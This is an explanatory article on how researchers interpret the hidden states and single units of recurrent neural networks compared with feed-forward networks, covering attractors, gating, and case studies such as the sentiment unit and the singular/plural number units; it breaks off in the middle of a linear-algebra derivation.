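# Interpreting the hidden states of recurrent neural networks, compared with feed-forward networks

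## What is a hidden state, and how does a recurrent network differ from a feed-forward one?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward from each step to the next. That list is the network's hidden state, and each number in it is a hidden unit. The items may be words, characters, sensor readings or the pixels of an image in a fixed order. The network has access to earlier items only through the hidden state. The design dates from the 1980s, and for much of the 2010s it was a standard choice for speech recognition and machine translation.

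Every neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. During training, a program adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. People don't set the weights by hand, so they don't know in advance what the trained network does with its numbers.

### The two equations

In a feed-forward network, signals pass once from input to output through successive layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and applies a fixed curve f to every entry. A recurrent network does nearly the same arithmetic:

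Feed-forward layer: h(l+1) = f(W(l) h(l))

Recurrent update: h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

The index l counts layers, and t counts steps through the sequence. The vector x(t) is the input at step t, and U is a second weight matrix that mixes this input into the state. A common choice for f is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. (Both formulas omit the constant offsets that real networks add.) A feed-forward network has a separate matrix W(l) for each layer, whereas a recurrent network uses the same W and U at every step, however long the sequence is, which engineers call weight sharing.

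Writing out three steps of the recurrent update in full gives

h(3) = f(W f(W f(W h(0) + U x(0)) + U x(1)) + U x(2)).

The nesting can be drawn as a stack of layers, which is called unrolling. Goldberg's lecture slides, *Recurrent Neural Networks (part 1)*, describe the unrolled network as a very deep feed-forward network with shared parameters and a new input at each layer. Suppose the hidden state has 100 units and the sentence has 50 words. The unrolled network then has 50 layers, which all use the same 10,000 weights in W. A feed-forward network of the same depth and width, with separate weights in each layer, would have about 500,000. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) explains that the standard training method unrolls the RNN and then treats it as an ordinary deep network.

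The equivalence holds for only one finite sequence at a time, because a feed-forward network has a fixed number of layers, while the recurrent rule can be applied any number of times. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) points out that a network without recurrent connections cannot store a bit of information indefinitely, even if its designer builds in delays. A recurrent network can store it for as long as its weights and inputs allow. In principle, its state depends on every item so far, though Goldberg adds that recent items will probably affect it more than old ones unless the designer prevents this.

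The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no such memory. It is feed-forward, but a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on all the earlier positions. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) compares the two strategies on a test from the 1990s, in which a network has to retain one bit from early in a sequence across a long gap. The test was so hard for recurrent networks that it motivated new designs, but it is trivial for a transformer, which can still look up the early item. The two also differ in how they can compute parity, meaning whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A recurrent network can keep one running answer and flip it at each 1. A transformer can work out the parity of pairs in its first layer, of groups of four in its second, and so on, which takes about log₂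 n layers for a string of length n.

### Gates

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal from early steps tends to shrink towards zero. The usual remedy is a gate, which is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry. The network computes the gate at each step from the current input and the previous state. A gate value near 1 lets an entry through, and a value near 0 blocks it.

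The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps an extra vector, the cell state, alongside its hidden state. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, its forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives, its input gate sets how much new information goes in, and its output gate sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a lighter design with two gates and no separate cell state. Its reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the calculation of a candidate new state. Its update gate z then blends old and candidate:

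h(t+1) = z · h(t) + (1 − z) · candidate

When z is near 1, a unit copies its old value. For interpretation, both designs are still recurrent networks that follow the update above, with a more complicated f. An LSTM's full state consists of its hidden state and its cell state.

### Recurrence in time and recurrence in depth

The recurrence described so far happens over time, with one update for each token (a word or piece of a word). Mamba and other state-space language models also work this way. A network can also apply the same layers repeatedly to the same token. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines a looped transformer as one that gets some or all of its depth by repeatedly applying shared layers to a hidden state. The update is h(r+1) = F(h(r)), where r counts loops, and no new token arrives between loops. Some designs, such as Huginn, which repeats a block of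 four layers, also feed in the original input again at every loop.

| | Feed-forward | Recurrent in time | Recurrent in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | different in each layer | same at every step | same in every loop |
| New input | at the first layer only | at every step | none, or the original input again |
| Number of updates | fixed by the design | the length of the sequence | a setting, or a stopping rule |

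Mozer and colleagues warn against confusing looping with recurrence in time, as people often do. A looped transformer still processes the positions of a training text in parallel. If its state at one word has to depend on its state at the word before, the newer state must be computed in a later layer, and after enough words there are no layers left. Looping raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Recurrence in time has no such limit, though they add that some recurrent designs use update rules too simple to take advantage of this.

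### What there is to explain

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its internal mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They describe two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each component does, or they can start with a human concept and look for a component that corresponds to it.

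An explanation of a recurrent network's hidden state has to cover both what the state contains at one moment and how it changes, because the network feeds the same numbers back into the same rule at the next step. In their history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an early example from 1991. Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to reduce the hidden states of a small recurrent network to a few dimensions, then followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

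Elman's path is called a trajectory. It runs through the state space, which is the set of all hidden states the network could be in. The state space has one dimension for each hidden unit, so it is a line for a network with one unit and a 100-dimensional space that nobody can picture for a network with 100.

### One unit that stores one bit

Take a network with a single tanh unit that feeds back into itself with weight w:

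h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t) + x(t))

If w = 0.5 and the state starts at h = 0.8 with no input, it goes to 0.38, then 0.19, then 0.09, roughly halving each time. Every other starting point also decays to 0, so the effect of any past input fades. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Here 0 is a fixed point, since tanh(0) = 0, and it is also an attractor, because nearby states move towards it.

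With w = 2, zero is still a fixed point, but an unstable one. A state of 0.01 grows to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, passes 0.5 at the sixth step, and levels off at about 0.96 by the tenth. A start at −0.01 ends at about −0.96. These two end states are attractors, and each has a basin, the set of starting states that end up at it. The positive numbers form the basin of +0.96 and the negative numbers form the basin of −0.96, with 0 as the border. In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) prove, for a gated unit that includes this one as a special case, that only 0 is stable up to a feedback weight of 1, and that above 1 there are two stable states with the border at 0.

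The slope of the update at a fixed point determines whether it is stable. Each step multiplies a small displacement by the slope, so the displacement dies away if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is outside that range. At h = 0 the slope is w. At h = ±0.96, with w = 2, it is about 0.17. In a network with many units, a matrix called the Jacobian replaces the slope, and finding the fixed points requires a numerical search.

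Inputs can move the state from one basin to the other. Suppose the unit is at +0.96 and receives a single input of −1. It drops to 0.72 and then, with no further input, climbs back through 0.90 and 0.95. Three inputs of −1 in a row take it to 0.72, 0.42 and −0.16. It is now in the negative basin and will continue to −0.96 without further input. A single input of −3 also moves it into that basin. Bengio and colleagues, who analysed this unit, call the effect latching and show that inputs below a certain threshold cannot change the sign of the state, however long they last. The threshold is about 0.53 for w = 2 and rises with w. The unit therefore stores the sign of the last input that was strong enough for long enough, but not its strength, because with a slope of 0.17, ten steps without input reduce a small difference between two states to about a sixty-millionth of its size.

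An attractor can also be a cycle of states. With w = −2, the unit ends up alternating between +0.96 and −0.96 forever. Larger networks can also have chaotic attractors, which never repeat. Attractors also depend on the input. If x is held at +1 in the w = 2 unit, the negative attractor disappears, leaving one fixed point near +0.99. Real inputs change at every step, so a real network has no fixed set of attractors. Pascanu and colleagues deal with this by splitting each step into a part that is always the same and a part that the input supplies, then studying the attractors of the constant part.

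A unit that can latch a bit will not necessarily learn to do so in training. Vecoven and colleagues built a recurrent cell in which each unit's feedback weight can vary between 0 and 2, so that the unit can switch between forgetting and latching. They trained several kinds of network to read 600 random numbers and then output the first one. Always answering 0 on this task gives an average error of about 1. Their best version reached an error of 0.0005, while a GRU reached 0.99 and an LSTM 1.00, no better than always answering 0. When they trained on sequences in which the number to remember could come anywhere, sometimes close to the end, the GRU's error on the original test fell to 0.04. The GRU could therefore store the number, but training on the original, harder sequences had not taught it to.

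The value 0.96 is where the curve tanh(2h) crosses the line h, and it has no meaning on its own. With w = 1.5 the resting values would be ±0.86, and with w = 3 they would be ±0.99, but the unit would store the same bit. The state's meaning depends on which basin it is in and what put it there. If an opening quotation mark sends the unit a strong positive input and a closing one sends a strong negative input, then any positive state, whether 0.96 or 0.3, means that the text is inside a quotation. The sign is also a convention, because if we flipped the signs of both the weights that bring input to the unit and the weights that carry its value to the output, a negative state would mean "inside a quotation" and the network's output would stay exactly the same.

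## Why are recurrent networks harder to understand than feed-forward ones?

Researchers often call recurrent networks opaque, but their reasons don't always have much to do with recurrence. For instance, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) attributes this opacity to the networks' nonlinearity and the high dimension of their hidden layers, but a feed-forward image classifier has both. An argument that recurrence itself makes networks harder to understand has to rest on the reuse of one rule at every step, or on the state that the rule feeds back to itself. There are five such arguments, and some are much stronger than others.

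### One rule for every step

Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus examined the image network AlexNet in 2014 and found that early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. This gives researchers a rough idea of what each layer does. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so its weights don't show a similar division between steps.

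Horoi, Lajoie and Wolf (2020), in *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks*, asked what a single recurrent step accomplishes. They trained a plain recurrent network with 200 tanh units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fed it each image one row of pixels at a time, over 28 steps. After the last step, a linear output layer predicted the digit from the hidden state, with about 93% accuracy on new images.

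The researchers then drew a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, using a method that keeps neighbouring points close together. By the fourth row the states had begun to separate by digit, with one cluster of 6s and another of 6s and 2s, but the output layer could not yet use this information. Accuracy was far lower when the researchers took the answer immediately after a given number of rows than when they first filled the remaining steps with blank rows. Blank rows contain no information about the digit, so the later steps must have been moving the state to where the output layer could use it. When the researchers added blank rows after a complete image, accuracy immediately dropped sharply, then rose and fell in a recurring pattern as the number of blank rows grew towards 500, which suggests that the state had entered a cycle.

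The steps of this network therefore have different roles, but those roles come from the state and the input at each step, and nobody could find them by inspecting the weights. Training may explain much of the dependence on length, since every training image had exactly 28 rows and nothing rewarded a state that was also readable at step 27 or 29.

Feed-forward networks may also depend less on separate layers than the AlexNet result suggests. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes experiments by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, which are deep image networks with connections that skip over layers. When Liao and Poggio forced layers to share weights, as a recurrent network does, performance on standard image tests stayed about the same with far fewer parameters.

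Having fewer parameters does not reliably make a recurrent network easier to explain. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes a recurrent network with 432 parameters that the center's researchers have not managed to explain fully. A better reason to think recurrent networks might be easier to understand is that all their steps share one state space. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, point out that successive feed-forward layers may map between spaces of different dimensions, whereas a single repeated rule maps one space into itself. Researchers can then study trajectories, fixed points and basins of attraction without first working out what every unit does.

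Pacifico and colleagues built classifiers in which each class has its own fixed point. The image sets the starting state, which should then move to the fixed point for the correct class. These classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters, but needed more computation to run. They are also an easy case to interpret, because the input arrives only at the start, so the fixed points do not shift from step to step.

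### A value that depends on history

A recurrent network's hidden state can depend on every input so far, so the same value of a unit may mean different things after different sequences, or at different steps of one sequence.

*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) tracked where recurrent networks store information they need later. The networks had 12 hidden units and received three separate yes-or-no facts, which they had to report after a delay. In one test, the facts arrived at steps 4, 7 and 10. At each later step, the researchers estimated how much information about each fact passed through each unit on its way to the output. In GRUs and LSTMs, a fact settled into particular units within about three steps and stayed there. In plain recurrent networks, it moved from unit to unit, so a label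 saying which fact a unit carried could be right at one step and wrong at the next.

This movement appeared when the delay before the answer was always the same length. When the researchers varied the delay between one and five steps during training, the plain networks also tended to keep each fact in place, so recurrence does not make the movement inevitable. A fixed delay probably lets the information be anywhere in the state until the one step when the output layer uses it.

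In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) derive the geometry of a network's hidden states from the geometry of its inputs. They argue that recurrent networks compute by warping their representations of a task's variables over time. If so, a map of what the hidden state encodes at one time step may be inaccurate at another.

Researchers don't expect the fifth unit of layer 3 in a feed-forward network to mean the same as the fifth unit of layer 4, because the network transforms its representations from layer to layer. The fifth unit of a recurrent network can also change meaning from one step to the next, but this is easier to miss because its incoming and outgoing weights stay the same. Both a transformer's vector for a word and a purely recurrent network's hidden state depend on earlier words, but only the transformer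 can still look those words up.

### Tracing causes around a loop

Circuit tracing methods follow influence between components, from a network's input to its output, to find the few components that produce a behaviour. In the wiring diagram of a recurrent network, two units can influence each other, so neither comes first.

Unrolling removes this problem. A at step 1 influences B at step 2, which influences A at step 3, so no loop remains. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes that no task strictly requires recurrence, because a recurrent network and its unrolled version differ only in how they implement the same computation.

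Unrolling a recurrent network into a feed-forward one doesn't make it easy to explain. Unrolled over 50 steps, a network with 100 units has 5,000 unit values to account for, and the diagram covers only one sequence length. A complete account of the digit network's 28 steps would leave out the cycle that appeared when the researchers added blank rows.

To test whether a unit causes a behaviour, researchers change the unit's value and see whether the behaviour changes. Hintze and colleagues note that noise in one unit at one step affects every unit afterwards, because the recurrent layer is fully connected. They instead set groups of units to zero after the network had received all the facts. Zeroing the units they had linked to a fact harmed the network's answers about that fact more than its answers about other facts.

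Changes commonly spread through feed-forward networks too. For example, noise in one unit of a fully connected layer reaches every later layer. Barez and colleagues describe a harder case in language models built from many small subnetworks, called experts, where changing one internal vector can change which experts later layers use. But changing a weight in a recurrent network alters every step at once, so the result doesn't show at which step the weight mattered. A researcher can avoid this problem by changing a single copy of the weight in the unrolled network, but this means going back to the larger diagram. Barez and colleagues still list tracing causes across state updates as an open question for the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV.

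### Changes that compound

A small change to the state at step 10 has an effect at step 60 that depends on the product of the 50 Jacobians in between. If each Jacobian multiplies the change by 1.1, it ends up 117 times as large, and if each multiplies it by 0.9, about half a percent of it is left.

The same product governs the training signal, which can therefore explode as well as vanish, as Pascanu and colleagues found. Deep feed-forward networks share the problem. According to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), they had vanishing signals until designers adopted the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a recurrent network, a ReLU can easily cause exploding signals instead, because the state no longer has an upper limit and the same weights act on it at every step.

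Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, identify a further difficulty that does come from reusing the weights. Changing a weight in a feed-forward layer changes one update, but in a recurrent network it changes them all, and a network with a long memory retains traces of many of those changes. They call this the curse of memory. Their simplest example is a single linear unit:

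h(t+1) = λ h(t) + x(t+1)

The closer λ is to 1, the longer an input affects the state. If the input stays at 1, the state settles at 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 that is 10, and raising λ by 0.001 changes it by about 1%. With λ = 0.99 the state settles at 100, and the same increase in λ changes it by about 11%. Both versions are stable, so exploding signals don't explain the greater sensitivity.

For random, unrelated inputs with an average square of 1, their formulas become

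average of h² = 1/(1 − λ²)

average of (dh/dλ)² = (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³

where dh/dλ is the rate at which the state changes with λ. Going from λ = 0.9 to λ = 0.99 makes the typical state about 3 times as large and its typical sensitivity about 31 times as large. If successive inputs resemble each other, the sensitivity grows faster still.

When every unit feeds into every other, each weight usually affects how quickly every pattern in the state fades, so this sensitivity spreads over the whole weight matrix. If each unit instead feeds back only to itself, the sensitivity is concentrated in a few parameters, and training can adjust to them. Zucchet and Orvieto trained both kinds of network to imitate another network with a long memory. The one whose units feed back only to themselves did much better, with a tenth as many parameters. GRUs, LSTMs and state-space models have gates or rescaling that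 also reduce this sensitivity.

Zucchet and Orvieto's result suggests a risk in explaining a recurrent network by simplifying it, although they study training, mostly in linear networks, and do not discuss interpretation. Rounding a weight or dropping a weak connection introduces an error that recurs at every step, so a simplification that is accurate for one update may be badly wrong after a hundred. Attractors can instead shrink errors. The latching unit with w = 2 reduced a small difference between states to almost nothing in ten steps, so a good deal of rounding would have little lasting effect on a network built from such units.

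### Overlapping memories

A hidden state has the same number of units however long the sequence is. If the network has to reproduce an item after a set delay, the state must record both what arrived and how long ago. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this temporal superposition. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Feed-forward networks do this too, but recurrent networks also store how long ago each feature arrived.

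In a linear recurrent network that starts from zero, the state is a sum over features i and ages s:

h(t) = Σ f_i(t−s) w_i(s)

Here f_i(t−s) is the value that feature i had s steps ago, and w_i(s) is the feature's input direction after s applications of the update. Ten features at twenty ages have 200 directions, which cannot all be at right angles in a state with 50 units. Reading out one memory therefore picks up parts of others. The review reports that linear networks trained by Sharma and colleagues arranged the ages of a feature in a rough spiral. Memories of the wrong age can then point away from the direction being read, so their contributions are negative and a ReLU at the output removes them. Nonlinear networks can also suppress old memories inside the state. Much of this geometry was observed in states with only two units, where it is easy to draw.

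A recurrent network can fail to recall something even when its state has room for it. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), models scored at chance on a task that needed two lookups in a row, although their states could hold eight times as much as the task required. Fading memories weren't the cause either, because the models did just as badly on the shortest sequences as on sequences four times as long. Changing the training but not the architecture fixed the problem. The paper attributes the failure to interference between memories when training gives too little guidance about which ones matter.

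Compression also helps the researcher, because everything a purely recurrent network retains from earlier inputs is in one place. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. The recurrent networks kept a count that went up with each token read, went down with each response and ended the sequence at zero. No single unit held the count, but the researchers could change how many responses followed by copying the relevant part of the state from one sequence to another. The transformers had no running count to read or change, and mostly recomputed the answer from the earlier tokens at every step. Even in the recurrent networks, after small changes to the task, the researchers' original method could sometimes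 recover the count only approximately or not at all.

In large models, the advantage of having a compressed state has been modest so far. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, expected this state to make Mamba and RWKV easier to steer than transformers. The usual steering method adds a vector to the residual stream. Adding a vector to the compressed state also changed the models' behaviour, but combining the two methods had only slightly more effect than the usual one alone.

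### The same task with and without recurrence

The cleanest comparison is in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2021), which studies networks where an encoder reads one sequence and a decoder produces another. The paper compares three versions. The first is purely recurrent. The second is recurrent but also has attention, so the decoder can draw on every encoder state. The third keeps attention but removes the recurrent connections, which makes it feed-forward, and adds a code for each position to the input.

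They split every hidden state into three parts:

h(t) = position part + input part + remainder

The position part is the average hidden state at step t over many sequences. The input part is the average of what is left after subtracting the position part, taken over all steps where the network has just read a particular word. The remainder is what is left after subtracting both parts, and it includes the effects of earlier words.

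On the simple task of replacing each word with its fixed translation, the remainder was negligible in the encoders of both networks with attention. The position parts of the encoder and decoder lined up, which directed attention to the right word, and the input part of that word's state pointed to the right translation. The recurrent version was as easy to explain as the feed-forward one, and differed only in that its position part came from its own dynamics instead of from the added codes. The split was of little use for the purely recurrent network, whose states had to carry information about many words at once and so had large remainders. Attention made the other recurrent network easy to interpret because its states no longer had to store most of that information.

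A harder task used commands such as "run twice", which the network had to turn into "RUN RUN". Both networks with attention got at least 98% of the words right, but they handled "twice" differently. In the recurrent network, the states after "twice" fell into three clusters, depending on the verb before it. In the feed-forward network, they formed one cluster regardless of the verb, and the network identified the verb by shifting attention to the previous word. To explain how each network handles "twice", a researcher has to examine the recurrent network's states and the feed-forward network's attention.

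Aitken and colleagues also measured how much the states for a given word varied, before and after subtracting the part due to position. On the command task, the subtraction removed 90% of the variation in the recurrent network with attention and 95% in the feed-forward one. On English-to-French translation, it removed only 8% and 25%. A simple account based on position therefore fails to explain most of what either network does when translating real sentences, and it explains somewhat less of what the recurrent network does.

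## Do single hidden units have meanings a person can name?

Some hidden units have meanings a person can name. In the 2010s, researchers found units whose values tracked quotation marks, the sentiment of a product review, or whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. But most units had no such meaning, and researchers later found that much of the information in the most famous units was also present in other units.

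### Word classes in whole states

The earliest evidence concerned whole hidden states. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences. A program had generated the sentences from 29 words, using patterns such as a human noun, then "eat", then a food. Each word was represented by a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in a different position for each word, so nothing in the input suggested that "boy" was more like "girl" than like "smash".

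After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and saved the hidden state after every word. Averaging the states for each word gave 29 vectors. Elman then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar vectors into groups, then joins those groups into larger ones to form a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, and verbs that need an object from those that don't. It also separated animate nouns from inanimate ones and humans from animals, with further groups for food and breakable things.

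Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging the hidden states could group words by class without any learning. Words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their average states would be similar even in an untrained network. Elman therefore clustered all roughly 27,000 individual states, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. Clustering the states of an untrained network would have been a more direct control.

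Elman also replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", without training the network further. The average state for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's place must have come from the network's state before the word arrived.

Elman's word classes are regions of the state space, and he warned that a single unit may mean nothing on its own. A much smaller network in the same paper, with only two hidden units, did have units with nameable meanings. It predicted the next digit in a stream of 0s and 1s, where every third digit was 1 if the previous two differed and 0 if they matched. One unit was highly active when successive digits were the same, and the other when they alternated.

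### Colouring text by the value of one cell

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) looked for units with nameable meanings in networks trained on real text. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel source code. Their largest LSTMs had three layers of 512 cells, where a cell is one entry of the cell state.

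To examine a cell, researchers ran text through the network, recorded the cell's value after each character and squashed it to between −1 and 1. They then used that value to colour the character on a scale from red to blue. A person looked for a rule that explained the colours.

Karpathy and colleagues found some cells that followed an obvious rule. One started high on each new line and declined with every character, in effect measuring the line's length. Others switched on inside quotations, code comments, or the brackets after an "if". Another became more active as the code was indented further. The quotation cell kept its value through a passage of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. They suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then also work on longer ones, as a unit that stores one bit would.

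Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interesting and interpretable role, so the coloured examples don't show what a typical cell does.

Colouring text by a cell's activation also cannot show whether the network uses that cell. The best LSTM predicted characters that depend on distant text better than a statistical model limited to the last 20 characters, so its state must have carried long-range information. This comparison doesn't show which cells carried it.

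Several cells had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, so these cells kept their values for a long time. No cell had a forget gate that stayed below 0.1. Such a cell would erase its past at every step and work like a feed-forward unit.

Searching hundreds of cells by eye takes a long time. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes a tool that lets the user select a phrase in the text and then finds the cells that are active throughout it. In one test, the developers trained an LSTM on artificial strings of nested brackets. When they selected a phrase at the fourth level of nesting, the tool found several matching cells, so the LSTM did not represent the nesting level in one cell alone.

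### The sentiment unit

The best-known example comes from OpenAI, where Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews for *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained it only to predict the next byte, which is usually one character in English text, and gave it no labels marking which reviews were positive.

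They then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the final cell state. They penalised large weights in a way that pushes most of them to zero, so the classifier relied on few units. When they inspected its weights, one unit stood out. On IMDb film reviews, this unit's final values formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A threshold on this value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

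They also held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. At +1 the network wrote praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints, such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, possibly because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. The evidence is a set of sample reviews, not a measured success rate, but it shows that the unit affects what the network writes, which coloured text alone could not show.

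Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, challenged the conclusion that one unit held nearly all the information about sentiment. When they removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs, accuracy barely changed and sometimes improved. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment unit alone.

The other units therefore added only 0.58 percentage points because they largely repeated the same information, not because they lacked it. Similarly, a second thermometer in a room adds little to the first but can replace it. This doesn't contradict the experiment with generated reviews, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a separate classifier rather than from the running network. In recurrent networks trained directly to classify sentiment, later researchers found the running total stored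 along a line attractor, which need not align with any single unit.

"The sentiment of the review" is also too broad a name for what the unit tracks. Radford and colleagues described it as a running estimate of local sentiment and suspected that their network concentrated on the last few sentences of long documents. Donnelly and Roegiest likewise found that the final cell state was particularly sensitive to the end of the text.

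### Units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, give the most detailed account of named units. They studied how a network predicts the right verb form when another noun separates the verb from its subject, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units, and other researchers had trained it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

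They tested each unit by ablation. They held the unit at zero, ran the test sentences and counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Ablating units 776 and 988 had by far the largest effects.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets" | 100% | drops by less than 10 points | drops by less than 10 points |
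| "the boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | drops by less than 10 points | 54.2% |
| "the boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | drops by less than 10 points |

On the constructed sentences, removing unit 776 greatly lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. On sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, where guessing would give 50%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. The real sentences mixed many grammatical patterns, which could hide a unit's role that was clear in the constructed sentences.

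When the network reads a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and the cell stores a strongly negative value. The input gate then mostly closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so "cars" cannot overwrite the value stored at "boy". The unit's output weights to singular and plural verbs differ clearly, so the stored value raises the probability of the singular forms. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

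Another unit helps control these gates. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict how deeply each word sits in the grammatical structure of its sentence, then examined the units to which the probe gave the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays positive from the subject to its verb and then drops abruptly, even when a clause with its own verb comes between them. It has unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and unusually strong negative connections to their input gates. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their values and block new ones. The probe also gave large weights to other units, but most had no easily readable pattern.

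Even this network stored number in more than two units. A probe that excluded units 776 and 988 could still read the subject's number from the other units for a few words, until the second noun arrived. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that tracked the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten harmed performance on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. Even when the network chose the wrong verb, perhaps because the other number units interfered, the two long-range units almost always held the correct number. So a person who knew only the value of the relevant long-range unit would sometimes mispredict the network's choice of verb.

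### Describing every unit automatically

Studies that start with a striking unit leave most of the network unexamined. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe every unit by the words that change it most. For each word w and unit i, they calculate the expected response:

s_i(w) = average of [h_i(t) − h_i(t−1)] over every step t at which the network reads w

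For an LSTM, the method uses the cell state in place of h. The words that draw the largest responses from a unit, positive or negative, serve as its description. Co-clustering then groups words and units at the same time, pairing each group of words with the units that respond to it most.

In a small LSTM language model, one group of words contained prepositions such as "with" and "for", and another contained "would", "could" and "should". Units 48 and 123 both responded to "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. Almost every word changed almost every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to many words. A list of a unit's top words therefore leaves out much of what changes it.

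The average also hides the effect of earlier words. Ming and colleagues compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same sentence with its two halves swapped. In a GRU trained on restaurant reviews, "though" caused a larger shift towards negative sentiment when it followed the praise. The expected response to "though" is the same in both sentences.

The method did help the team find a fault in the restaurant network's training data. Negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the network's groups, and the team discovered that the data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, these words appeared in the groups and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

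Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, test cells as an engineer might test an electronic component, instead of looking for nameable meanings. They take one cell from a trained LSTM, with its weights, and feed it an input that jumps from 0 to 1, then a smooth wave. They measure how strongly and how quickly the cell responds. A cell might be described as "slow, with a large response". Such a description works as well for stock prices as for text, but it doesn't identify what the cell represents.

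Hasani and colleagues checked these descriptions by ablating each cell in networks with 128 cells. In the networks that classified digits and predicted carbon dioxide levels, removing cells with larger responses tended to do more damage. In the network that classified protein structures, removing any cell made about the same difference. They count this as a success because they had predicted roughly equal contributions. However, the strength of the response to the jump varied almost as much between cells in the protein network as in the digit network, so they could not have determined from this measurement alone which cells would matter. An isolated cell also receives no input from the other cells, which help set its gates at every step in the real network.

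### When a unit is a natural thing to study

The numbering of units is a choice that the network's designers made, and in some networks it has no special significance. Consider a recurrent network without a nonlinearity:

h(t+1) = W h(t) + U x(t), with output y(t) = V h(t)

Take any invertible matrix R and define a new state g = R h. Then

g(t+1) = (R W R⁻¹) g(t) + (R U) x(t), with output y(t) = (V R⁻¹) g(t)

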